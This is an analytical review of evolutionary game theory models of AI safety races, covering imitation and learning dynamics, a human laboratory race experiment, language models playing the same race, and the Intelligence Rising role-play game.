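Real firms can copy only what they see or suspect. If a successful company publishes a strict safety policy and secretly ignores it, its imitators may end up safer than the company they copied. If imitators wrongly suspect a careful company of cutting corners, they may cut corners themselves.

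Timing makes comparison harder still. Firms pay for precautions in every round, but the benefit is avoiding a setback, perhaps years later, and the prize comes only at the end. Firms that reviewed their strategies halfway through a race would have only market income to compare. At the standard settings, with safe and unsafe rivals equally common, a safe developer makes 1.4 per round after paying for precautions, and an unsafe one that has had no setback makes 1.35. At a selection intensity of 0.1, a safe developer would then copy an unsafe one about half the time. With the prize included and a setback probability of 0.6, the figure is 87%, so almost all the pressure to cut corners in the short race comes from the prize, which no firm has received yet.

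### Disasters that end the process

In the baseline model, both developers survive a setback to compare payoffs and race again, even when it also wipes out a safe rival's earnings. After the worst AI disasters, however, there would be no later round in which developers could learn.

Suppose each race has a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves no survivors. The chance that anyone survives five races is 59%. Any survivors would have records of five races without a disaster, and those records would look the same if the risk had been 1% or 50%. Less serious incidents, such as those behind the training pauses of 2026, can provide evidence of the larger danger, but a firm must then infer the risk of a disaster it has never seen.

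The share of time that a population spends safe in the very long run also means little if the race is likely to end long before then. At a setback probability of 0.9, five unsafe firms that race in pairs and try one safe policy a year wait 6.6 years on average for safety to catch on. If unsafe development also carries a 10% chance each year of a disaster that permanently ends the race, the disaster has roughly a 40% chance of coming first. With 100 firms, the wait would be thousands of years, and the disaster would almost certainly come first.

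### Could the averages stand for forecasts?

A defender of the baseline model can reply that firms don't need to wait for a disaster. They employ people to estimate risks, and 1 − p_r could represent those estimates. A firm would then compare what it expects to earn from each strategy, rather than what firms earned last year.

The mathematics also works for players that don't copy anyone. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025), a player compares the payoff of its current strategy with that of a randomly chosen alternative and switches with a probability given by the same Fermi function. Selection intensity then measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs, so a player with a low value often switches by chance.

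This is a good answer to the problem of rare failures if the forecasts are reasonably accurate. But with few failures to learn from, the forecasts could easily be wrong, and firms could disagree. Suppose a risk is high enough that all five firms should be safe, but each has a one-in-five chance of underestimating it and cutting corners. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one firm cuts corners, and in a race among all five, a single firm doing so is enough to take the prize from the rest.

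Forecasting also removes the spite effect from the model's predictions. A firm that forecasts its own payoff has no reason to cut corners if that would lower the payoff, no matter how much it would hurt its rivals. It chooses the best response to its rivals' current behavior, which is the calculation behind a Nash equilibrium.

A firm that can forecast a disaster nobody has seen should also be able to forecast how its rivals will react, which is easier. At a setback probability of 0.6, cutting corners against a safe rival earns 1.2 instead of 1, so a forecast that covers only one race favours cutting corners. If the rival then cuts corners too, both earn 0.6 in the next race. The firm gains 0.2 once and loses 0.4 in every later race, so it does better to stay safe unless it expects the current race to be the last. Imitators become unsafe at this level of risk, but a firm that looks one race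 further ahead is already a strategic player and may stay safe.

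## Do the equations need a crowd of imitators at all?

The replicator equation can describe two firms that copy nobody and know nothing about each other's earnings. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) derived it from a learning rule that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller proposed in the 1950s. Under that rule, a player repeats an action more often after it has brought good results. If the derivation carries over to AI companies, the 98 bystanders in the baseline model matter much less.

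### Learning from one's own results

In this kind of learning, a firm has no fixed strategy. It is safe with probability x, and it adjusts x after every round according to the payoff u it has just received, on a scale from 0 to 1:

after a safe round, new x = x + u(1 − x)

after an unsafe round, new x = x − ux.

Write u_S and u_U for the average payoffs from safe and unsafe rounds. The firm is safe with probability x and unsafe with probability 1 − x, so on average x changes by

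x × u_S(1 − x) − (1 − x) × u_U x = x(1 − x)(u_S − u_U).

The average change in x per round equals x times the gap between the safe payoff and the firm's overall average payoff. This is the replicator equation with one firm's probability of being safe in place of a population's share. If the two developers are each safe half the time, and their invented payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2 are divided by 4 to fit the scale, x falls by an average of 0.031 per round. In the population of imitators, the safe share initially fell at a rate of 0.125, which is the same figure before dividing by 4.

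The match holds for the average change, but a single firm can end up far from the average. Börgers and Sarin therefore take a limit in which rounds come faster and each one changes x by less, so that luck evens out. If a firm starts at x = 0.5 and its rival is always safe, safety earns 1 and cutting corners earns 0.75. At full step size, the firm has a 42% chance of never trying safety, because each unsafe round still earns 0.75, which makes another unsafe round more likely. With steps a tenth as large, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,500, but the firm then needs roughly 184 rounds to get from 50% to 99% safe. The derivation therefore needs many rounds instead of many firms, and a race for AI supremacy may not have that many rounds.

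Still, the result partly supports the baseline model. When two such learners start the short race undecided, they drift on average towards safety if the setback probability is above 0.78 and towards unsafe development if it is below. This is the same threshold as in the baseline, even though there is no population. But the starting point now matters. At a setback probability of 0.7, two firms that begin 90% safe drift towards full safety, whereas imitators in the baseline end up unsafe wherever they start. For five undecided learners in one race, the threshold is 0.98, compared with 0.94 in the baseline. The spite effect disappears because a firm that looks only at its own results gains nothing from a rival's loss.

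The particular learning rule isn't crucial. In *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016) studied players who respond to each action's total payoff so far, and found that several properties of the replicator equation carry over. For example, dominated strategies die out, and strict Nash equilibria, where each player has a single best choice, are stable. However, Börgers and Sarin note in a working-paper version that learning matches the equation only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, probability matching also plays a role, which means people use an action about as often as it succeeds instead of settling on the best one. Dridi and Lehmann (2014) add that even simple trial-and-error learning is hard to analyse without simplifying assumptions and a focus on the very long run.

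Learners who care about the future can behave quite differently. Zheng and colleagues review work on Q-learning, a method in which a player keeps a running score for each action that includes the rewards it expects later. Two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated at high rates when they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards, and defected when they gave weight to neither. The short race is a prisoner's dilemma at setback probabilities between 0.33 and 0.67, where the replicator equation predicts unsafe development. So even among learners, the prediction in that range depends on how much weight they give to future rewards.

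### When copying is the sensible thing to do

Imitation can be the best policy available to someone with very little information. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996, final version 1998), Schlag considers people who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, a person sees what one other person did and earned, and forgets all earlier rounds. Schlag looks for rules that never lower the expected payoff, whatever the true odds are.

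Only imitative rules pass this test, because an action nobody has shown you might be the worst one. Among them, Schlag singles out proportional imitation. Never copy someone who earned less, and copy someone who earned more with probability

(their payoff − your payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

The more obvious rule, "imitate if better", can make people worse off. Suppose safety always yields 7, while cutting corners yields 10 with probability 60% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 6. Under "imitate if better", a safe firm that observes an unsafe one switches 60% of the time, while an unsafe firm that observes a safe one switches only 40% of the time, so cutting corners spreads despite its lower average. Under proportional imitation, the switching probabilities are 0.6 × 3/10 = 18% and 0.4 × 7/10 = 28%, so safety spreads.

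This partly solves the problem of rare disasters. Suppose the unsafe firm usually earns 3 but has a 10% chance of losing 30, while the safe firm earns 1. Firms that copy whoever did better last time will spread unsafe conduct. Proportional imitators will on average abandon it, because they respond only weakly to a gain of 2 but strongly to a loss of 31.

However, the rule requires a firm to know the worst possible outcome. If that outcome were −1,000 instead of −30, a safe firm would copy a lucky unsafe one only 0.2% of the time, so a firm that took AI catastrophe seriously and followed the rule would hardly copy anyone. Schlag proves that when payoffs have no bounds, no rule that responds to them passes his test.

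The race models use the pairwise imitation rule instead of this one. At the baseline selection intensity of 0.1, a poorer firm is 24 percentage points more likely to copy a richer one than the reverse when their payoffs differ by 5, and 46 points when they differ by 10, which is nearly proportional. But an unsafe winner that avoids a setback out-earns a pair of safe developers by about 100 per round, and at that gap the rule is practically "imitate if better". Schlag finds "imitate if better" best only for people who can observe average payoffs instead of actual results. The baseline makes this assumption, which he describes as difficult to motivate.

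Schlag's recommended rule is the same for any population size, which supports applying it to a handful of firms. Only the step from the rule to the replicator equation needs a large population. But the agents in his model lack foresight. As Ania notes, the result concerns a game against nature, where payoffs don't depend on what others choose. Schlag extends it to people who meet opponents at random, but each person still treats the opponents' behaviour as fixed. With full information about payoffs and current behaviour, he writes, the best rule is to choose the best response.

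Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) study two players who do affect each other. They show that in many symmetric two-player games, a player who imitates the best performer can hardly be beaten by any opponent, however clever. A company that copies its rival may therefore be hard to exploit over many rounds. But it can keep level with its rival while both are unsafe and badly off. A firm could also lose the entire prize by losing a single round.

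### Growth and bankruptcy

Unsafe conduct could spread without anyone learning anything, if careless firms grow faster than careful ones. Let a firm's capacity grow at rate g. Its share x of the industry then changes according to

dx/dt = x × (g − average growth rate of the industry),

where larger firms count for more in the average. This is the replicator equation again, and here it is simple arithmetic that holds for two firms as well as for 2,000. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 41% of the computing power that it and OpenAI used between them. If capacity grew as fast as Epoch AI estimates that spending is growing, fourfold and threefold a year, Anthropic's share would reach 55% in two years. Whatever Anthropic does about safety would then govern a larger part of the industry, even if safety had nothing to do with its growth.

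Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, describes the common informal version of this argument, that market forces drive out any firm that fails to maximise profit. Armen Alchian gave a more careful version in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Anyone still driving later must be on that road, although none of them chose it for a good reason. Similarly, profitable firms can survive without having planned well.

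Alchian's argument works only if there are enough travellers for someone to find the right road. If there are twenty roads and each traveller picks one at random, the chance that nobody picks the right one is practically zero with a thousand travellers but 77% with five. Similarly, five AI companies may not include one that combines strong safety with fast growth.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of industry on selection in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow settled routines for producing, investing and doing research. Firms with profitable routines expand, and firms that do badly search for better ones, sometimes by copying. This is probably closer to real companies than the baseline model is, since a developer's approach to safety depends partly on habits and staffing that can't change quickly.

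Later work showed that the survivors need not be the profit maximisers. In Schaffer's model, firms with market power survived by hurting their rivals more than themselves. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found in 1999 that a firm that maximises the value of its payments to shareholders eventually goes bankrupt, because it pays out money it could have kept as a reserve. Firms that hold back more can survive indefinitely.

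The same logic applies to safety, but the outcome depends heavily on the timescale. Suppose a safe firm grows by 40% a year, and an unsafe one doubles every year but has a 10% annual chance of ruin. The unsafe firm has a 73% chance of surviving three years, and if it does, it will have grown eightfold while the safe one has nearly tripled. Its chance of surviving 50 years is about 0.5%. Selection favours the safe firm in the end, but investors and governments watching a three-year race would most likely see the unsafe one win. Selection also couldn't favour the safe firm if the unsafe firm's ruin destroyed both.

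### Choosing between equilibria

Evolutionary models can also help identify which equilibrium to expect when there are several, a question that the assumption of strategic play leaves open. The replicator equation is connected to Nash equilibria through its rest points, which are mixes of strategies that no longer change. At a rest point, every strategy in use earns the same. If some unused strategy would earn more, a few newcomers using it would multiply and upset the mix. So a rest point that survives small disturbances must be a Nash equilibrium.

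Not every Nash equilibrium is stable. In the game with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, the tipping point of two-thirds safe corresponds to a Nash equilibrium where both players randomise, but small disturbances push the population away from it. Only all-safe and all-unsafe are stable, and selecting between them requires continual mutation, as in the model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

Mailath concludes from this literature that people eventually play a Nash equilibrium in a range of settings. He thinks equilibrium is best understood as the resting state of a community whose members grope towards better choices without looking far ahead. On this view, anyone who uses a Nash equilibrium to predict how AI companies will behave already relies on an assumption about learning, even if they don't state it.

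But Mailath explains that the players in that story are naive in two ways. They don't think their own behaviour can affect what opponents do later, and they usually overlook that opponents are adjusting too. This naivety is reasonable for a driver deciding who gives way at a junction, but hard to believe of a company that knows its four main rivals by name.

Mailath also reports that evolutionary models give little support to backward induction, which means working back from the last move to see which threats and promises are credible. A threat to resume racing if a rival breaks a safety agreement deters the rival only if the rival believes it. Using evolution to choose among the equilibria of a strategic AI race therefore may not lead to the ones that backward induction would select.

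### The crowd around the race

Frontier AI has few developers, but many people and businesses surround them, including start-ups that build on the leading models, researchers who move between labs, investors and users. Many of them are anonymous to one another, make repeated choices and see what others like them are doing. The economist Martins notes that Amartya Sen thought evolutionary game theory could contribute a lot to the study of "conventional rule-following", and conventions about AI are likely to form in these groups.

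Peyton Young's 1993 model of adaptive play shows how such a convention can take hold. Grüne-Yanoff (2013) explains in *Models of Mechanisms* that each player samples some recent plays, assumes that others will behave the same way next time, and chooses the best reply. Young also lets players make occasional mistakes. Suppose pairs of start-ups combine their products, each decides whether to test its own part for safety, and the payoffs are again 4, 0, 3 and 2. A start-up that looks at ten recent cases will test if at least seven of them involved testing. If nobody tests, it takes seven exceptions in the sample to make a start-up begin testing, but if everybody tests, four exceptions are enough to make it stop. When mistakes are rare, the start-ups mostly don't test in the long run.

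In a 2015 survey, Young applied models of this type to duelling, contract terms, retirement ages and contraception. In such cases, one person's choice hardly affects the group, and a custom can last for generations before it suddenly changes. A custom among AI start-ups would have to form much faster.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, model the users of AI assistants in a similar way. They instructed three language models to write either selfish or collective strategies for games where individual and group interests conflict. In a simulation, 512 users then played in groups of 4 or 64 and could switch to the model and attitude of someone who had done better, under the same pairwise imitation rule as the AI race papers. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did badly. Willis and colleagues say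 their analysis shows where imitation would lead but not how soon, and they simulated the copying instead of observing it. But their assumptions fit the setting, because AI assistants do have hundreds of users, who can tell each other which assistant they have and how satisfied they are.

The crowd's behavior can change the game that the developers play. At a setback probability of 0.6, a developer in the short race earns 1.2 by cutting corners against a safe rival and 1 by staying safe. Suppose a convention of refusing to deal with unsafe developers spreads among buyers, and an unsafe developer's prize shrinks in proportion to those buyers' share of the market. Once they make up more than a sixth of the market, cutting corners against a safe rival earns less than staying safe, and two developers who trust each other can both stay safe. An evolutionary model would suit the buyers, and a strategic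 model would suit the developers.

### Does the biology carry over?

Some philosophers and economists doubt that social scientists were justified in borrowing these equations from biology, where payoffs stand for offspring and successful traits spread because their carriers reproduce. Robert Sugden, who had himself used evolutionary models to explain conventions, complained in 2001 that game theorists had adopted the biologists' framework without investigating what takes the place of natural selection in society.

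Grüne-Yanoff develops the objection by arguing that sharing an equation doesn't make learning and natural selection the same mechanism. He compares treating them as one to concluding that ducks and rabbits are similar because the same drawing can look like either. Social scientists have to choose a specific learning rule to arrive at the replicator equation, and other equally plausible rules lead to different equations. They also average away people's mistakes. And the models can take so long to settle that their long-run predictions are irrelevant to people, a point for which he quotes the economist Joel Sobel.

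Another problem with imitation is that it requires one player to compare its payoff with another's. In *Evolutionary game theory, interpersonal comparisons and natural selection* (2011), Grüne-Yanoff argues that social scientists must either try to make sense of such comparisons or give up the natural-selection interpretation by switching to a mechanism that avoids them, such as learning from one's own results.

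The comparison problem is milder for AI companies in one respect, since profits are in dollars. But the payoffs in the race also include the harm from a disaster and the value of coming first, and a company founded out of fear of AI may weigh those very differently from one that wasn't. Governments competing over security and prestige have no common unit. The other side of the dilemma matters little here, since the regulatory advice doesn't depend on a resemblance to biology.

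Defenders reply that this evolution was never meant to be genetic. *In the light of evolution VIII*, a collection on Darwinian thinking in the social sciences, notes that social scientists soon replaced reproduction with imitation, social learning and other ways of adapting. Potochnik, in *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, argues that the standard account of how game theory moved into biology exaggerates the divide between human behaviour and evolved traits. Veit, in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Interdisciplinary Integration*, sees the field as a real integration of economics and biology.

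A more specific answer to the complaint about hand-picked rules is to let the learning rules compete as well. Binmore and Samuelson build such a model in *Muddling Through*. In *On the Evolution of Imitative Behavior*, Bjoernerstedt and Schlag find that when people have little memory and don't know the odds, evolution favours the class of imitative rules that passes Schlag's test. This is some reason to expect sensible imitation among people in that position, though AI companies differ from them in having good memories and employing analysts.

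How serious the objection is depends on what the model is for. In *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange* (2011), Grüne-Yanoff traced the field's history and found that biologists try to link their models to particular empirical cases, while economists mostly use theirs to explore concepts and possible explanations. A mechanism that could operate is enough for a possible explanation of why developers cut corners, but advice to regulate at one level of risk and hold back at another has to rest on the mechanism actually at work, especially in a small industry.

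The choice of mechanism changes the outcome in the spite example. When one of five safe firms starts cutting corners at a setback probability of 0.7, its payoff falls from 1 to 0.9, while the others get 0.75. Imitators tend to copy the unsafe firm. If firms instead grow in proportion to their payoffs, its share of the industry rises from 20% to 23%. If it learns from its own results, it tends to go back to being safe, because that earned it more. Among 100 firms, all three mechanisms would work against the unsafe firm.

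## How did people and language models play a laboratory AI race?

Fernández Domingos and Han ran their AI race experiment with people from Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies for pay. Each participant played a single race against one other person, and both took the role of a company seeking "technological supremacy". In every round, the two chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned income in each round:

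| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. (The instructions mistakenly gave this average as ten.) Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

A setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, but only winners and players who tied could suffer one, so losers kept their earnings however often they had been unsafe. As in the baseline model, the risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

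### What people did

Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. From the second round on, they made these choices:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitude to risk to predict how often they acted unsafely. They measured that attitude before the race by having each participant choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

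The first failure is fairly informative, because the study could have missed a small effect of risk but probably not a large one. If we treat participants as independent, the data are compatible with a range from about 5 percentage points less unsafe play at 90% risk to about 6 points more.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment later, after noticing that many people opened with an unsafe move and then reacted to their rival. An updated version of their model predicted a clearer difference at a lower risk, and people were more often unsafe at 10% than in the other two treatments. However, the three treatments ran on different dates and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the participants at 10% but only 23% at 60%. The differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude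 to risk.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. They looked at what had happened just before each choice and found that people were more likely to be unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe. The coefficient of 0.64 means that a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 1.9. Someone who would otherwise be unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% of the time after their rival was unsafe.

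Fernández Domingos and Han put falling behind in their title, but the evidence that it leads to unsafe choices is weaker. If both players were safe in the previous round, being half a step behind raises a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 54%. The effect is barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. Among participants who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

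Even the estimated effect of the rival's last move depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout the race. With this adjustment, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move drops from 0.64 to 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the original association may therefore reflect differences between pairs, although players' reactions to their rivals could have caused those differences.

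Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. They also point out that they never varied the competition. Every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so there is no comparison group to show how people behave without competitive pressure.

Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a later study co-written by Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the regression on the public data and got almost identical coefficients. It also trained an algorithm to predict people's choices from both players' last moves, the gap between them, the risk level and the round number. The algorithm's balanced accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

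### Did people copy success?

A participant who becomes unsafe after a rival's unsafe move might be copying success, since the rival earned more and moved further in that round, or might be reciprocating, which means repeating the rival's last move regardless of what it earned. The two explanations predict different moves after a round in which the participant was unsafe and the rival was safe. The participant earned 2.4 in that round and the rival earned 0.6, so someone who copies the higher earner should stay unsafe, while a reciprocator should switch to safe.

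The regression coefficients can be converted into odds of an unsafe choice, with the odds after two safe moves set to 1 and the players assumed to be about level:

| Previous round | Copying the higher earner predicts | Reciprocity predicts | Odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Safe | Safe | 1.0 |
| Participant safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.9 |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | Unsafe | Safe | 0.8 |
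| Both unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.4 |

The third row is evidence that people did not copy success. People who had just out-earned a safe rival by being unsafe were no more likely to be unsafe in the next round than people who had just come out of a safe round. In the preregistered regression, their odds of being unsafe are lower, at about 0.5.

Planning ahead could also explain why a player returns to safe moves, as reciprocity does. Half a step is enough to win the prize, and every further unsafe round adds to the risk of losing it. A planner who has gained half a step may therefore go back to being safe at the same point in the experiment as a reciprocator.

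Each person in this experiment played once and saw one rival, so no one could copy a strategy that had done well in completed races, the way developers do in the baseline model. The results don't rule out that people would copy success if they could watch several competitors over a longer period.

### How much does the evolutionary model explain?

Fernández Domingos and Han fit a model to these results in which a population of 100 uses the pairwise imitation rule, with occasional mutation. Its four strategies are always safe, always unsafe, conditionally safe, and one that opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival's previous move. The last two are reciprocal, meaning that players who use them copy their rival's moves within a race. Between races, members of the population copy whichever strategy earned more. The experiment gives some support for copying within a race, but it could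 not measure copying between races.

With strong selection, the model's predictions are far from what people did:

| Maximum risk | Model with strong selection | People |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% unsafe | 64% unsafe |
| 60% | 98% unsafe | 56% unsafe |
| 90% | 2% unsafe | 56% unsafe |

The model predicts nearly all of the change in behaviour between 60% and 90%, but people's behaviour didn't change in that range. They may have become somewhat safer between 10% and 60%, where the model predicts almost no change.

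To fit the data better, Fernández Domingos and Han raise the mutation rate to 0.05 and reduce the selection intensity from 2 to 0.01. The lower selection intensity reduces the probability that a player copies someone who earned 20 units more in the race from practically 100% to 55%. The model then reproduces the general pattern, in which unsafe play is most common in the 10% treatment and differs little between the other two.

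This fit is weak evidence that people behave like the model's imitators. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strategies after seeing how people played, and they had only three averages to fit. The four strategies form two pairs, and each pair is the same strategy with safe and unsafe swapped, so if payoffs had no effect, exactly half of all moves would be unsafe. All three human averages are within 14 percentage points of half, so a model with enough noise would almost certainly come fairly close to them. In the model's favour, the updated version did predict a clearer difference at low risk before the researchers ran the 10% treatment.

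The order in which the strategies take over as the risk rises doesn't depend on imitation either. Fernández Domingos and Han show that it matches the Nash equilibria of the same game. The reason is visible in what a player earns on average over a whole race, rounded to whole units:

| Player and rival | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally safe against the same | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Opens unsafe, then copies, against conditionally safe | 87 | 62 | 47 |
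| Always unsafe against the same | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Conditionally safe against always unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

When the maximum risk is 60%, a player gains by opening unsafe against a conditionally safe rival (62 rather than 59), so two conditionally safe players are not in equilibrium. Two players who are always unsafe earn only 27 each, but one who switched to conditional safety would earn even less (17). When the maximum risk is 90%, a player does worse by opening unsafe against a conditionally safe rival and better by switching to conditional safety against an always unsafe one. A conditionally safe player facing an unsafe rival falls half a step behind and loses the race but keeps its income, which is now better than winning and probably losing everything.

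Always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can beat an always-safe player with one unsafe round. At a maximum risk of 90%, a rival who is unsafe in one of nine rounds has only a 10% chance of a setback and earns about 99 on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

Strategic players would therefore also move towards conditional safety as the risk rises. The evolutionary model adds a spread of behaviour around that prediction, and most of the spread comes from the noise. A model of strategic players who sometimes make mistakes might fit the three averages equally well, but Fernández Domingos and Han did not test one.

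### Seven language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported on seven AI language models that played the same game, each against a copy of itself. The study compares 60 sequences of moves from each model with those of 340 people. The paper's title refers to frontier models, but five of the seven come from OpenAI's and Google's cheaper lines. The other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

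The table shows how often each was unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column comes from a separate analysis of whole races. That analysis sorted people's play into four broad types, then assigned each model's sequences to the nearest type.

| Player | Share of unsafe moves | Share of sequences in the most common type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
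| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| People | 56% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 83% |

People varied much more than most of the models. A different analysis found eleven common patterns in the first five rounds, and the human participants produced all eleven. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, both of which start with a safe move from each side.

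The models also differed in what they reacted to. When an algorithm predicted people's next choices, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight. It carried only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, the model whose share of unsafe moves was closest to the human share, so a model can match people's average without responding to a rival as people do. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in the weight of the rival's last move, at 51%, but it made unsafe moves less than half as often as they did.

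The models' responses to risk differed just as widely. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe in every round at a maximum risk of 10% and in 54% of rounds at 90%, a much larger change than people showed. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 12% to 15% of rounds at all three risk levels.

#### More than two companies

The study also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, for a total of 6,120 decisions. Only the two OpenAI models took part.

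| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% | 84% |

In the baseline model, adding developers to a race makes unsafe conduct more likely to prevail. Neither language model became steadily more unsafe as the number of companies grew, but this is a weak test of that prediction. Each combination of language model, risk level and number of companies had only ten races. Adding a company also changed the income per round and lengthened the prompt, so the study can't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

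Position in the race didn't have a consistent effect on safety. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was in last place, which resembles the fear of falling behind in the human study. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, leaders were unsafe more often (63%) than companies in last place (50%). The researchers suspect this reversal is a selection effect, because companies that are often unsafe get ahead and are then counted as leaders.

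#### What these simulations can show about firms

The simulations show that payoffs alone don't determine how the race goes. With the same rules and the same prize, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% to 83% depending on which language model was playing. Predicting how AI companies would behave would therefore require some account of how they make decisions, as well as their payoffs.

They are much less useful for predicting those decisions. A single description in the prompt could change the result more than any feature of the race. Describing the executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore make the simulated companies reckless or responsible by rewriting one sentence. In the human experiment, people's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation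 to how often they played unsafely.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The study tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but got the updated state of the race right only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters and changing the story around the game altered its choices by up to 34 percentage points. Larger models may do better, but the study didn't give them the same test.

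Finally, every model played against itself, so the competing companies shared the same tendencies, whereas real AI companies have different leaders, investors and views of the danger. If a company let a language model make development decisions, tests like these would be evidence about that model, rather than about the executives it stands in for. The tests would still have to use the company's actual instructions, because the prompt strongly affects the results.

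### Role-playing the race

People in the laboratory race could not talk, sign an agreement, lie to a regulator or attack a rival. Players can do all of these in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI futures that a group of academics has run since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, there are usually four teams, which play as governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game uses cards and dice and takes four to five hours.

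*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 of these games between 2020 and 2024. Teams chose their moves secretly and at the same time. The companies usually raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI.

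These moves are strategic, and most have no counterpart in the baseline model. A company that presents one safety policy to a government and follows another is trying to influence what the government does next. A military strike on the leader is a response to what the leader is about to do, before there is any payoff to copy. The closest match among the formal models is Root's, in which the two countries sabotage each other and may strike first.

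Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that race conditions in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. No single change of leadership could matter that much in a population of 100 interchangeable developers.

The games are weak evidence about how often any of this would happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on the organisers' impressions and discuss how bias may have affected those impressions. The organisers also helped create the world in which the teams acted, and no comparison group played under different rules. Players spent an afternoon in their roles without risking their own money or careers, which may have made aggressive moves more attractive to them than to real decision-makers.

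*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early paper on the game, presents role play as a way to explore plausible futures, identify critical decisions, educate people and raise awareness. Measurement was not the original purpose either. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to use the game to help the Trump administration see that some coordination on AI development is needed. A game can serve these purposes well without giving reliable frequencies.

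Intelligence Rising also can't settle whether companies imitate one another. The teams have little to copy because they have different roles and play only one game. A team playing the Chinese government can't simply adopt the strategy of a team playing OpenAI, and nobody knows which strategy has worked until the game is nearly over.

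## Do small groups of competitors imitate, or do they reason?

Unlike the laboratory AI race, some experiments let people watch several competitors over many rounds and see what each one earned. People in these experiments imitate successful competitors mostly when they know little about the game, have just started playing or face several rivals. Otherwise they tend not to imitate, but they rarely choose the exact best response that a Nash equilibrium requires.

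### Copying among neighbours

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues set out to measure the copying rule that evolutionary models assume. They had 400 biology students play 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours, who stayed the same throughout in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten. Each round, students chose either to cooperate with all four neighbours or to defect against them all, then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned.

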